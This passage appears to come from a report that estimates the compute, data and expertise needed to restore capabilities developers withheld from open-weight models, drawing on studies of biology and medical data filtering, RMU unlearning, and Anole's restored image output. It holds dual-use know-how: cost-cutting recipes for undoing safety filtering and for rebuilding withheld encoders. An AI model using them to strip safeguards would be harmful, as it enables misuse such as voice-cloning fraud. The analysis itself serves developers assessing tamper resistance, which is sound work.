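After researchers set a target level of performance, they still have to choose a unit for the compute needed to reach it. They count training compute in steps, tokens, GPU-hours, arithmetic operations or dollars, or as a share of the compute used in the original training. The same run can look trivial in one unit and substantial in another.

### What each unit leaves out

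A training step is one update of the model's weights, and the compute it uses depends on the batch, the group of examples the model processes before each update. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) needed 350 steps to teach a model the biology they had kept out of it. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, one version of the Pythia news sorter needed 306. The step counts are similar, but each of the 350 steps processed about 520,000 tokens and adjusted 254 million weights, while each of the 306 processed 64 news stories and adjusted 4,096 weights.

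Token counts can be compared across training runs with different batch sizes, but a larger model uses more compute per token. A report also has to state whether the count includes repeats. Anole's training images contain 6 million tokens, and the model was trained on them three times, so 6 million and 18 million are both correct.

A count of GPU-hours leaves out the type of processor and its utilisation, the share of its top speed that a job reaches. In a testimonial for AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, the comics company Dashtoon reports that machines with Nvidia's H100 processor performed three times as well as those with the older A100. A testimonial is weaker evidence than a benchmark, but if that ratio held for Anole, the same training would take about 1.3 GPU-hours instead of 4.

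Compute can be counted in floating-point operations, which are individual additions and multiplications. This count doesn't depend on the processor, and laws on AI usually use it to set their compute thresholds. But most published counts are estimates from the size of the model and the number of tokens, and they leave out the time processors spend waiting. A figure in dollars doesn't show when the processors were rented or on what terms, and a share of the original training compute doesn't show how large the original was.

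### The Anole run in dollars

Eight GPUs running for half an hour use 4 GPU-hours. In November 2026, Thunder Compute, which rents out GPUs, compared other sellers' prices for the 40-gigabyte A100 GPU. DoiT's *AWS EC2 p4d.24xlarge* tracks what AWS charges for a machine with eight of these GPUs, and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists the rate for booking one in advance.

| Seller and terms | Dollars per GPU-hour | Dollars for 4 GPU-hours | Price from |
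|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai, on demand | 0.59 | 2.36 | Thunder Compute |
| AWS, spare capacity at a fluctuating price | 1.35 | 5.40 | DoiT |
| AWS, advance booking | 1.475 | 5.90 | AWS |
| AWS, on demand | 2.745 | 10.98 | DoiT |
| Google Cloud, on demand | 3.67 | 14.68 | Thunder Compute |

Some of the low rates come with conditions. AWS's advance bookings last at least one day, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*, so a half-hour job means paying $283 for 24 hours of the whole machine. AWS can also take back spare capacity mid-run. A small seller may be better for a job this short. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA A100 GPU Price in 2026* lists the 80-gigabyte A100 at $1.49 an hour, billed by the minute, so half an hour on eight of them would cost about $6 if eight were free at once.

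The price depends on the date as much as on the seller. AWS cut its on-demand prices for A100 machines by up to 33% in June 2025 (*Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances*, 2025), so a month earlier the run might have cost about $16. Prices can also rise. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract went from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026 (*The Great GPU Shortage*). On-demand processors had sold out by then, so a restorer would have had to wait, and a dollar figure doesn't reflect that delay. Over a longer period, the H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. The same restoration would look less than half as expensive at the later rate.

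### The Anole run in operations

Passing one token through a network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Anole has 7 billion parameters and saw 18 million tokens, so this forward pass took in total about

2 × (7 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The estimate ignores any caption text and the work of comparing tokens with one another, which should both be small here.

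In ordinary training, a backward pass follows, which works from the error in the output back through the layers to find how each weight should change. This takes about four more operations per parameter per token, two to carry the error signal through a layer and two to calculate the changes to that layer's weights. Training a whole network therefore takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations.

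Training only the output head avoids most of the backward pass. With the usual loss, the gradient for the row of weights belonging to token k is

(p_k − y_k) × h,

where y_k is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. The forward pass has already produced the token's probability p_k and the internal state h. Nothing below the head is due to change, so the error signal can stop there. What remains is about two operations for each of the fewer than 40 million trained weights, which adds roughly 0.6% to the forward pass. Training all of Chameleon on the same images would have taken three times as many operations.

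An A100's nominal top speed is 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At that speed, 4 GPU-hours (14,400 seconds) would allow 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. The estimate for Anole is about 6% of this, whereas large, well-tuned training runs often reach 30% or more. The rest of the time may have gone to loading the model, reading images or running parts of the backward pass that the job didn't need. At 40% of top speed, a single A100 could do the estimated operations in 34 minutes.

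A restorer could reduce the compute further by storing intermediate results. The frozen layers turn the same picture into the same states every time, so the restorer could run them once on each picture, save the states (less than 60 gigabytes) and train the head on the saved copy. That would cut the operations to about a third. Chern and colleagues had no particular reason to do this when the whole run took half an hour, but the published 4 GPU-hours is clearly more than the job required.

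### One recipe, one price

A measured cost always belongs to one recipe. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* makes this explicit by defining recovery time only for a stated choice of which weights to train, which rule adjusts them, how large the adjustments are and how the restorer samples examples. The cheapest cost is the minimum over every recipe that reaches the target, so

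cheapest cost ≤ cost of any recipe that worked.

A successful restoration gives only an upper limit on the minimum compute needed to restore the capability, because someone may later find a recipe that uses less.

In the Pythia experiment, the experimenters retrained each of the fourteen versions, which differed only in the scale s, five times with the same recipe, using a different ordering of the examples each time. They recorded the step at which each run first sorted 70% of a validation set correctly (guessing gives 25%). The median was 1 step at s = 1, 31 steps at s = 0.0625, 136 at s = 0.03 and 306 at s = 0.02. At s = 0.015 and below, no run reached 70% within the 500-step limit. When training stopped, the version with s = 0.015 sorted 66% of a separate set of test stories correctly, and the one with s = 0.01 only 31%.

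Because training speed is proportional to s², the version with s = 0.015 would probably have passed after about 540 steps, and the one with s = 0.00001 after more than a billion. Raising the learning rate to offset the small scale reduces the billion steps to about one step. Someone who had seen only the results without this adjustment might well have advised a developer that a smaller s makes a model safer to publish.

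The experimenters built the obstacle themselves, and real obstacles will rarely disappear when someone restoring a capability changes a single setting. Chameleon's history still supports the same conclusion. *Chameleon Plus Fine-Tuning Pipeline*, from the training-software project Align-Anything, describes how another team restored image output with 4,600 training images instead of Anole's 5,859. The Anole team later needed only four. A hundred passes over those four would take about 2% of the operations in the published run, though nobody has shown that the resulting output is equally good.

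### Turning a loss into compute

Performance can also be expressed in units of compute, as Shilov and colleagues did because differences in loss are hard to interpret. Reducing the loss from 10 to 9 takes little training, since a model at that level is close to guessing, while reducing it from 3 to 2 takes much more.

They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried three ways of keeping biology out of it. The weak filter removed the articles that a classifier labelled as biology, 3.7% of the text, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. The third method, selective gradient masking, sets aside a small part of each layer, allows training on the biology articles to change only that part, and sets that part to zero after training.

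To convert the results, they trained four unfiltered models of 34 to 254 million parameters, with 20 tokens of text per parameter. They counted each model's compute C as 6 × parameters × tokens and fitted a curve to the losses:

loss = α × C^(−β).

The curve can be used to estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's loss. The compute penalty is the percentage by which this falls short of the compute for the full unfiltered run. A penalty of 95% on biology means that an unfiltered model would match the filtered model on biology after 5% of the full run's compute.

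| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on neighbouring subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

The negative penalties arose because the filtered models were trained on more general articles with the freed compute. The 99% figure is less certain than the others because the smallest of the four unfiltered models used about 1.8% of the largest one's compute, which puts the 1% equivalent outside the fitted curve. Shilov and colleagues also caution that loss is only a stand-in for what a model can do.

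The last column comes from a retraining test, in which every weight was trained on an equal mix of biology and other text until the loss on biology matched the unfiltered model's. A model treated with RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training, needed only 50 steps in the same test. The original training took 9,689 steps of the same size, so even 350 steps are only 3.6% of the original compute.

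A 96% penalty therefore doesn't mean that restoration takes 96% of the original training compute. The filtered model already knew English and much else that an unfiltered model spends most of its compute learning, and half of its retraining text was biology. The penalty also didn't rank the methods by how hard they were to undo, since gradient masking left the model with a smaller compute equivalent than the strict filter did but took the same number of steps to reverse. The conversion is a good way to describe how much capability a model lacks or has regained, but measuring the compute needed to restore it requires retraining the model.

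Retraining runs of similar size can be very different percentages of the original compute. The 350 retraining steps took about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, close to the estimate for Anole, and that was 3.6% of the original model's compute. If Meta had trained Chameleon on just 20 tokens per parameter, Anole's run would be about 0.004% of Chameleon's original compute. Meta almost certainly used many more tokens, which would make the percentage even smaller.

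### The cost of each use

Restoring the head takes compute only once, but generating images takes more each time. Anole needs 1,024 tokens per image, or about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, so generating some 17,600 images takes as many operations as the whole training run. It probably takes fewer images to match the training run's GPU time, because the model generates tokens one after another but can process all the tokens of a training image together. The number of tokens per image matters most to people who make many images per task. *Thinking with Generated Images*, in which a model draws pictures as part of its reasoning, gives Anole's fairly small number of tokens per image as one reason for choosing it.

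Nvidia recommends comparing cloud services by the cost per million tokens instead of the hourly rental price (NVIDIA's *Which cloud provider has the best GPU pricing for AI workloads?*). The company has processors to sell, but the advice suits this part of the cost, as long as the tokens lead to something usable. If each attempt costs u and a share q of attempts succeed, a usable result costs u / q on average, and n usable results cost

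one-off cost + n × u / q.

Suppose that generating an image takes 30 GPU-seconds. One restorer uses 4 GPU-hours for training and gets a usable image in 10% of attempts, and another uses 400 GPU-hours and gets one in 80%. (All these numbers are invented.) A usable image then takes the first restorer 300 GPU-seconds and the second 37.5, so the second recipe uses less compute overall after about 5,400 usable images. A fraudster who needs one convincing picture would choose the first recipe. The full model also uses compute to produce each usable image, so only the compute beyond that amount is due to the restoration.

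### Compute outside the training run

Chern and colleagues describe Anole on its download page as the product of "minimal additional training". This description covers the final run, but preparing the data and testing the model also use compute.

Generating data can take more compute than training on it. To build a bilingual collection of children's stories for another experiment, Shilov and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, translate the English originals into 718 million tokens of Spanish. They then trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens in the two languages, which takes about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. Any translation model with more than roughly 320 million parameters would use more operations than that just to write the Spanish. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's size, but it is almost certainly far larger, so a report that gave only the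 training compute would leave out most of the total.

Filtering similarly takes work that is easy to overlook, because a restorer must also examine the examples they discard. If the Anole team had used Chameleon to choose the best 6,000 of 100,000 candidate pictures, reading them all would have taken nearly six times as many operations as the training. The team may have chosen the pictures by eye, which uses hardly any compute but takes somebody's time.

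The compute used for evaluation adds up when tests are repeated. A test that has Anole generate 2,000 images takes about 11% as many operations as its training run. A team that ran this test on ten versions of the model, including those from pilot runs and failures, would use more compute on testing than on the final training run.

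## How much data is needed, and what does it cost?

The cost of the data needed to restore a capability is the amount of data multiplied by its unit price. The amount depends largely on what the published model already knows about related subjects, and the price depends on where the examples come from. A set of examples that is free to download may cost several hundred thousand dollars to produce again.

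### Data inherited from earlier training

A model that has read a great deal of English needs less Python code to learn Python than a new model does. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this saving in units of data. They trained some models on Python alone, and others of the same sizes on English text before Python. For each model that had read English, they worked out how much Python a model without English would have needed to predict Python code equally well. The effective data transferred is that amount minus the Python the English-trained model actually used. As long as Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

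D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β.

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, both in characters. N is the number of parameters, excluding token and position embeddings. The exponents α and β determine how fast D_T grows with fine-tuning data and model size, respectively, and k sets the overall scale. For transfer from English to Python, the fitted values were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

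For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 140 million characters, so each character of Python has the effect of roughly 470. Hernandez and colleagues read a figure of about 1,000 off their measured curves for the same case, so the formula underestimates it by a factor of about two.

Because α is only 0.18, extra data soon adds little. Doubling the effective data transferred with the same model would take about 47 times as much Python (2^(1/0.18)). Anole's larger datasets also brought only small gains, though images and code may not follow the same curve.

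The model's earlier training text also matters. When half of it was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the example above, each character of Python then has the effect of about 1,800 characters. So if a developer withholds Python but leaves in Java and C, restoring Python takes much less data.

Hernandez and colleagues tested the formula only on Python, and only for predicting the next token in plain text, so it may not hold for paired data such as recordings and transcripts. It also fails when data is plentiful. Their smallest models, given more than 100 million characters of Python, did better without any pretraining on English. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) models test loss directly from the amount of pretraining and the amount of fine-tuning data, without using equivalent data. That form is easier to use for a restorer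 with a target loss.

### Withholding a skill and giving it back

Marosi and Antal ran something close to a controlled restoration. They trained small language models on records of chess games, in which each token is a move. In about 7% of positions, the player to move is in check and has to get the king out of danger. The replies to check were included in the models' input, but the models were not trained to predict them. Later, they started training the models to predict these replies too, and counted the tokens until a model put 60% of its probability on legal moves when in check. They divided this count by the number of tokens a new model of the same size needed to reach the same level.

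The twelve chess models tested had 9.7 to 431 million parameters. When training started from the saved copy with the best general predictions, they needed between 0.10% and 0.78% of the tokens that a new model needed to learn the withheld capability. At 64 million parameters, a new model took 110 million tokens and an already trained one took about 270,000, or two training steps. The withheld data were moves made in reply to a check, and the trained model needed roughly 19,000 of them, compared with nearly 8 million for the new model.

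A saved copy usually contains only the model's weights, but the program that adjusts them also uses running averages from recent training. Marosi and Antal spent 50 steps rebuilding those averages and raising the learning rate, still without correcting the model's replies to check. Including these steps brought the total to 3.1–7.5%. This higher range is the right measure of compute because the 50 steps take processor time. The lower range, which excludes them, is the right measure of data because the steps can use any chess games and require no extra examples of the withheld skill.

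Marosi and Antal tested whether a trained network learns anything faster than a new one by scrambling the moves. The scrambled rule replaced each correct move with a different one, and the substitution was always the same. New models learned the real and scrambled rules at speeds within 6% of each other, but trained chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one. In one comparison at 9.7 million parameters, a trained model needed 0.79% of what a new model needed to learn the real rule, and 12.7 times that, or about 10%, to learn the scrambled one. General training therefore reduced the requirement for even an arbitrary rule by a factor of about ten, and knowledge of chess reduced it for the real rule by a further factor of nearly 13.

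The models had learned much of the skill from the rest of the game. In another experiment, Marosi and Antal trained models only on games without any checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the player's actual move highest among the legal replies 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for models with ordinary training and 29% for guessing. Although they ranked legal replies almost as well as the ordinary models, they still put much of their probability on moves that left the king in check. The returned examples mainly had to teach them which moves the rules forbid, much as Anole's training images only had to repair Chameleon's output head.

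The 60% level is fairly low. At the first check in new games, an ordinary 64-million-parameter model put 91% of its probability on legal moves, and one without the corrections put 45%. Reaching 60% therefore recovers only about a third of the gap, so the figures below 1% are for a partial restoration.

The examples also have to cover the whole skill. Marosi and Antal trained one of the models that had never seen a check on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block with another piece. The model's probability of a legal reply to a knight check rose from 0.57 to 0.90. In positions where the only legal reply was a block, it fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35. Training on the same number of blocks raised the probability in those positions to 0.89. Each result comes from a single training run, but the difference is large.

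Models of molecules behaved similarly. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters in which a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. A model trained without corrections on those digits gave the right digit a probability of 0.0004. After two training steps with the corrections restored, the probability was 0.36.

### Better models need less

The cost of restoring the withheld skill fell steeply as the models improved at everything else. The table shows the results of restoring it from three points in the same model's training. The largest models have 7 billion parameters and were trained on web text, and the skill withheld from them was naming the capitals of countries.

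| Withheld skill and model size | Cost of an early return | Cost of a middle return | Cost of a late return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to check, 9.7 million | 24% | 11% | 0.79% |
| Replies to check, 24 million | 11% | 3.5% | 0.66% |
| Replies to check, 64 million | 11% | 0.90% | 0.25% |
| Capitals, 7 billion, first run | 15% | 11% | 1.8% |
| Capitals, 7 billion, second run | 22% | 12% | 1.1% |

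All costs are given as shares of the tokens a model needs to learn the skill from the start. When Marosi and Antal returned the capitals at three even earlier points, neither 7-billion-parameter model reached the required level within 592 million tokens, more than a third of the number needed to learn from the start.

To predict the cost, they look at an ordinary model of the same size that has made the same general progress, and ask how far it has passed the required level. They measure the distance in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the ordinary model's score. Each extra unit lowered the cost about tenfold in chess and web text, and about fourfold for molecules. In chess the relation is roughly

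cost = 0.30 × 10^(−1.12 × surplus).

If the required level is 0.60 and the ordinary model scores 0.85, the surplus is 1.33 and the predicted cost is about 1%.

The published model's score is a much less reliable predictor of how much data a restoration will need. Among 207 restorations of models that had almost none of the withheld skill, the comparison with an ordinary model correctly identified which of two restorations needed less data 85% of the time. The models' scores did so 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A developer who finds that the published model scores near zero has learned very little about how much data a restorer will need. The developer can make the comparison with an ordinary model if it has a full model, but an outsider usually can't.

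The largest test of a whole subject used the Rust-filtered 7-billion-parameter model. When Marosi and Antal resumed training on unfiltered text, the model closed half of the gap in accuracy on Rust terms after 9.4 million tokens, 2.1% of the 450 million the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Closing three quarters of the gap took 40 million tokens (3.4% of what the unfiltered model had needed for that accuracy), and closing nine tenths took 341 million (13%). Rust made up only 0.22% of this text, so the three totals included about 21,000, 89,000 and 757,000 tokens of Rust material.

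These percentages somewhat understate the data needed, because the filter had let through 259,000 Rust tokens during the original training. Counting those tokens raises the three figures to 28%, 13% and 18% of the Rust in the unfiltered model's training data. However, the leftover tokens are unlikely to fully explain why restoration took less data than the original training. Marosi and Antal also trained twelve smaller models without any documents on astronomy, Rust or Chinese, and eleven of them closed half of their gap with 1.9–7.5% of the subject's tokens. Only one closed three quarters of its gap before the experiment ended.

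### How filtering can work better and still be easy to undo

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite. They removed medical content from the training text of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One version of the filter discarded whole documents. Another hid individual tokens, so a page on farming could stay without its sentence about food poisoning.

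Both filters worked better as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the full training compute to match the token-filtered model's loss on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model's. Shilov and colleagues would call these compute penalties of 99.99% and 97%. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

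Rathi and Radford then trained the filtered models on medical research articles until their loss matched the unfiltered model's. According to Marosi and Antal, this took less than 0.2% of the number of tokens used in pretraining, the main training of a model, and the share fell as the models grew. The 1.8-billion-parameter model was pretrained on about 36 billion tokens, so it needed less than about 70 million tokens of medical text.

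Both results can hold because, as with Shilov and colleagues' biology filters, a compute penalty doesn't measure how much training it takes to restore a capability. The factor of 7,000 reflects how little medicine the filtered model picked up by accident. An unfiltered model reaches that level very early in its training and keeps learning medicine afterwards, while the filtered model hardly does. The 0.2% reflects how quickly the filtered model learns medicine once it is trained on the articles, because it already has general knowledge.

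The chess experiment shows both trends in one set of models. During training, the odds of finding a legal reply to check grew fivefold for an ordinary 9.7-million-parameter model but only 1.5-fold for a model without the corrections. The gap between them widened, but the cost of closing it fell from 24% to under 1%.

The data needed for restoration can also fall as a percentage of pretraining data while rising in total tokens, and a restorer has to collect the total. Rathi and Radford's largest model was trained on about 30 times as much text as their smallest. If the share needed for restoration had fallen to a tenth over that range, the largest model would still have needed three times as much medical text. Marosi and Antal mention a filtered model of 6.9 billion parameters that resisted restoration when another group trained it on 300 million tokens, several times the 70 million above.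 The two results don't contradict each other, because 300 million was only 0.055% of that model's pretraining tokens.

Rathi and Radford trained the models on medical articles to restore the capability, and measured recovery by the loss on medical articles. They didn't report whether the restored models could pass the exams again. Restoring that ability may take more data, or different data.

The way a developer withholds a skill changes the amount of data needed to restore it by about a factor of ten. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the token filter, which hides words, took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, which suppresses knowledge after training. Undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as much. In Marosi and Antal's chess models, acquiring a skill that had never been taught took 5 to 20 times as many tokens as recovering one that had been learned and then lost. Small leaks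 also reduce the training needed to acquire the skill. Models that had kept 3% of the corrections needed only a quarter as much as models that had kept none.

### Pairs that a published part can make

The cost of the data depends on the price of each example as well as the number needed, and for some capabilities that price is close to zero. Suppose a developer publishes an image encoder but withholds the matching decoder. A restorer can run the encoder on any picture and store the resulting list of numbers, called an embedding, with the original to make an embedding-image pair. If a processor encodes 500 pictures a second, a million pairs take about 33 minutes. The restorer still needs the pictures, but they can show almost anything and don't need captions or other labels.

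A published decoder can also supply data for training a missing encoder. Mistral withheld Voxtral's encoder, but the published model still produces sound tokens and turns them into speech. A restorer could have it read thousands of sentences aloud and save each recording with its tokens, which gives the pairs a new encoder must learn from. But the published model has only 20 voices, and an encoder trained only on those may fail on other voices, which voice cloning requires it to handle. To fix that, the restorer could run real recordings through the new encoder and the published decoder, and train the encoder until the output matches the original sound. That would take recordings of many people, but no transcripts or labels.

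Making other pairs requires a model that does the reverse task. The published Chameleon could describe pictures, so it could have written the captions for training an image generator. Such captions contain the describing model's mistakes, and a restored model will learn to generate images from those flawed captions.

If the published parts lack the information a capability depends on, the restorer has to get it elsewhere. To teach a model to judge which of two voices sounds more natural, people have to listen and choose. Teaching it to imitate a particular singer requires recordings of that singer, and lawful use will normally require a licence. Teaching it to predict how well a chemical compound dissolves requires laboratory measurements. Another model can generate estimated answers, but training on them mostly passes on what that model had already learned. Measurements may also take months,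 and more computing power won't shorten them.

### Four ways to price the same data

The market price, which is what a seller charges for a dataset or a licence, is the best measure when the restorer can buy the data, because it is what they would pay. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) lists licensing deals between AI developers and The Atlantic, Reuters, Wiley, Vox Media, Reddit and Shutterstock, but doesn't give the prices. Even a known price for a publisher's whole archive would be a poor guide to what a small group would pay for a thousand recordings. Some owners may also refuse to sell to anyone who wants to undo a developer's omission.

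The labour cost of recreating a dataset is the amount people would have to be paid to make an equivalent one. Kandpal and Raffel calculated this for the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that a person writes 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. That comes to about $2.14 per thousand words. They note that their own paper took considerably longer to write than the roughly two hours this speed implies.

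Even so, for every model, writing the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. They summarise the range as 10 to 1,000 times, although their figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 6,000. Their training costs cover hardware, energy and, for some models, staff salaries. Their assumed writing costs are almost certainly too low. They estimate that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing, or about 80 cents a word.

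The method also gives a very wide range of costs for a restoration. Closing nine tenths of the Rust gap took about 757,000 Rust tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, a rough rule for English and a rougher one for code, that is about 570,000 words. The labour of writing them would cost $1,200 at Kandpal and Raffel's rate and about $450,000 at the encyclopaedia's. The training run would take about 32 hours on an A100 if the processor reached 40% of its top speed, which would cost $48 at $1.49 an hour. The labour would therefore cost between 25 and 9,500 times as much as the computing, although a restorer could have downloaded the code for free.

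Synthetic generation means using another model to produce the examples, usually for a fee. Mistral charged $16 per million characters for speech, so an hour of speech (around 54,000 characters) costs about 86 cents at that rate. This is usually the cheapest way to get many examples, but it only works if an available model already has the capability. In that case, the restorer may not need to restore anything unless they want a version that runs on their own machine. The provider's terms may also forbid using the output to train other models.

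With collection plus filtering, the restorer gathers a large pool of raw material and keeps the useful part. The cost depends on how rare that part is. In Marosi and Antal's web text, a restorer would have to search about 450 tokens for each Rust token, about 190 for each astronomy token and nearly 670 for each Chinese token. Searching is cheap if a program can do it. A classifier with a few hundred million parameters could read the 341 million tokens in the Rust example in under an hour on one A100. Rathi and Radford built such a classifier to remove medical words, but a restorer could use it to collect them.

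How strictly to filter training data depends on how much compute is available. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares models trained on the best 3%, 10% or 30% of a pool of web text, or on the whole pool. The strictest filter gave the best results with little compute, but lighter filters did better with more. Someone restoring a capability on a small compute budget should therefore expect to discard most of the text they collect.

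### A worked example

Suppose a restorer needs 100 hours of good Hindi speech with transcripts for the imagined Voxtral trained without Hindi. The wages, working times and rejection rates below are invented.

The restorer hires people to read prepared texts aloud. An hour of recorded speech takes a reader 2.5 hours, with breaks and repeated sentences, at $10 an hour. A checker then needs 1.5 hours to compare that recording with its text, at $15 an hour. The checker rejects 20% of the recordings because of noise or misread words, and the restorer pays for those as well. The cost of one accepted hour is

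(2.5 × $10 + 1.5 × $15) / (1 − 0.20) = $59.38.

To get 100 accepted hours, the readers have to record 125. That takes 500 hours of work (312.5 of reading and 187.5 of checking) and costs about $5,940. If the checker rejected half of the recordings, the work would rise to 800 hours and the cost to $9,500. A restorer who counts only the examples in the final dataset can easily miss the cost of the rejected recordings.

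Wages change the total even more. Kandpal and Raffel cite estimates that people who label data for AI earn from $1 to $50 an hour. At those rates, the same 500 hours would cost between $500 and $25,000. Hours can be compared between countries and years, so reports should always give them alongside the dollar cost.

The next table shows what the same 100 hours would cost if obtained in each of the four ways. It assumes that a licence costs $80 per hour of speech, including checking, that synthetic speech costs 86 cents an hour, and that a program picks the most promising 125 hours from a free collection. It also assumes the same checker and rejection rate throughout, although in reality these would differ between sources.

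| Method | Obtaining the speech (invented) | Checking it (invented) | Total (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | $8,000 | included | $8,000 |
| Labour to recreate | $3,125 | $2,813 | $5,938 |
| Synthetic generation | $108 | $2,813 | $2,921 |
| Collection plus filtering | about $0 | $2,813 | $2,813 |

Once the recordings are nearly free, almost all the money goes to checking them. A transcription program that caught most of the faulty ones would save this restorer a lot, but it would make mistakes of its own, so a Hindi speaker would still have to listen to a sample. The restorer can also use fewer recordings by training on the same ones several times. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which language models lost little quality when trained on the same text four times.

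### What free data leaves out

Most people restoring a capability start with data that someone else paid to collect. The Anole team took its pictures from a public collection, and Rathi and Radford took their medical articles from the Common Pile, a large body of openly licensed and public-domain text. Kandpal and Raffel name two similar collections, the Open License Corpus and Common Corpus, and say such collections contain hundreds of billions to trillions of words. For speech, they mention Mozilla's Common Voice, where volunteers record sentences and annotate recordings.

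A public dataset lowers the restorer's costs because other people have already done the work. If volunteers had made the Hindi recordings, they would have done the 312.5 hours of reading without pay. At Kandpal and Raffel's rate, the 70 million tokens of medical text would cost about $110,000 to write, but that covers only the typing. The laboratory work and clinical trials the articles are based on cost far more.

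For a developer who wants to know how long an omission will last, what the restorer actually spends matters most, because restorers don't have to pay again for work that already exists. The cost of producing the data matters when no public dataset covers the capability. A developer might then expect restoration to take months and many thousands of dollars, but that would hold only until somebody published a suitable dataset for an unrelated reason. Data can also become harder to get. Kandpal and Raffel report that more and more websites ask AI developers not to copy their text, though they also cite evidence that developers routinely ignore such requests.

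Kandpal and Raffel address the separate dispute over whether developers owe the original writers money, and argue that they should pay. They also present the opposing view, using the example of an engineer who earns a promotion with what she learned about Rust from a blog post and owes the blogger nothing. When they wrote, American courts had not settled whether training on copyrighted text counts as fair use. The answer affects the price of a restoration most for a company that wants to sell the restored model, because it may have to license its data. It matters less to a fraudster who needs a hundred recordings of one person's voice and will take them without paying.

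## How can expertise be measured?

Restoring a withheld capability takes expertise as well as rented processors and data. That expertise is hard to price because much of it never appears in papers or code, and the people who have it often can't say which parts matter. Sociologists were studying this kind of knowledge in physics laboratories in the 1970s.

### A laser nobody built from papers alone

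In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the skill reached seven British laboratories. Collins interviewed members of all seven, and later members of the five North American laboratories that helped pass it on. He found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried and there was plenty to read. The laboratories had learned through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser.

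Contact with another person helped only if that person had built one. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but no practical experience, and both failed.

One reason is that a document includes only what its author thought worth showing. Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Q&A*. Somebody building a laser from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long, giving it too much inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current) for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

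The builders could also be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A second laboratory found this machining impossible. Two others succeeded completely, one with electrodes filed roughly from templates and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that better contact between laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 in this case.

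Some scientists deliberately withheld information because they feared competition. They answered visitors' questions but didn't volunteer anything, and one described his policy as "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A builder who lacks a crucial detail can't tell whether the other laboratory hid it or never noticed it, so the difficulty of working from papers measures secrecy as well as tacit knowledge.

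### Does the barrier last?

Skill that exists only in people can disappear with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, use the historical record and designers' recollections to argue that if design work stopped and nobody trained new designers, part of the knowledge would be lost. Starting again would then require some reinvention. A restored model is harder to lose, because anyone can copy its weights exactly. But if the group that restored it has dispersed, restoring the next model may cost nearly as much as restoring the first.

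*The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) offers a "skeptical economist's guide" to tacit knowledge. Its framework, which *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* applies, covers the range from knowledge nobody can put into words to knowledge that is fully written down. In between is a great deal that people could write down but haven't, perhaps because it would take effort and few readers want it. If most so-called tacit knowledge is like this, the barrier to acquiring it is only the effort needed to write good instructions, and it falls once enough people want them.

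Collins's own case partly supports the sceptics. A later article on the laser included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow the article, although it first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances. Companies had also begun selling finished lasers, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own.

The expertise barrier probably weakens faster in model training than it did in laser building. A training script contains every setting that was used, including those nobody thought to mention, whereas a laser's circuit diagram leaves out the length of the leads. But a script works only for the model and data it was written for, and it doesn't show what to change for another model.

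### What is tacit in training a model

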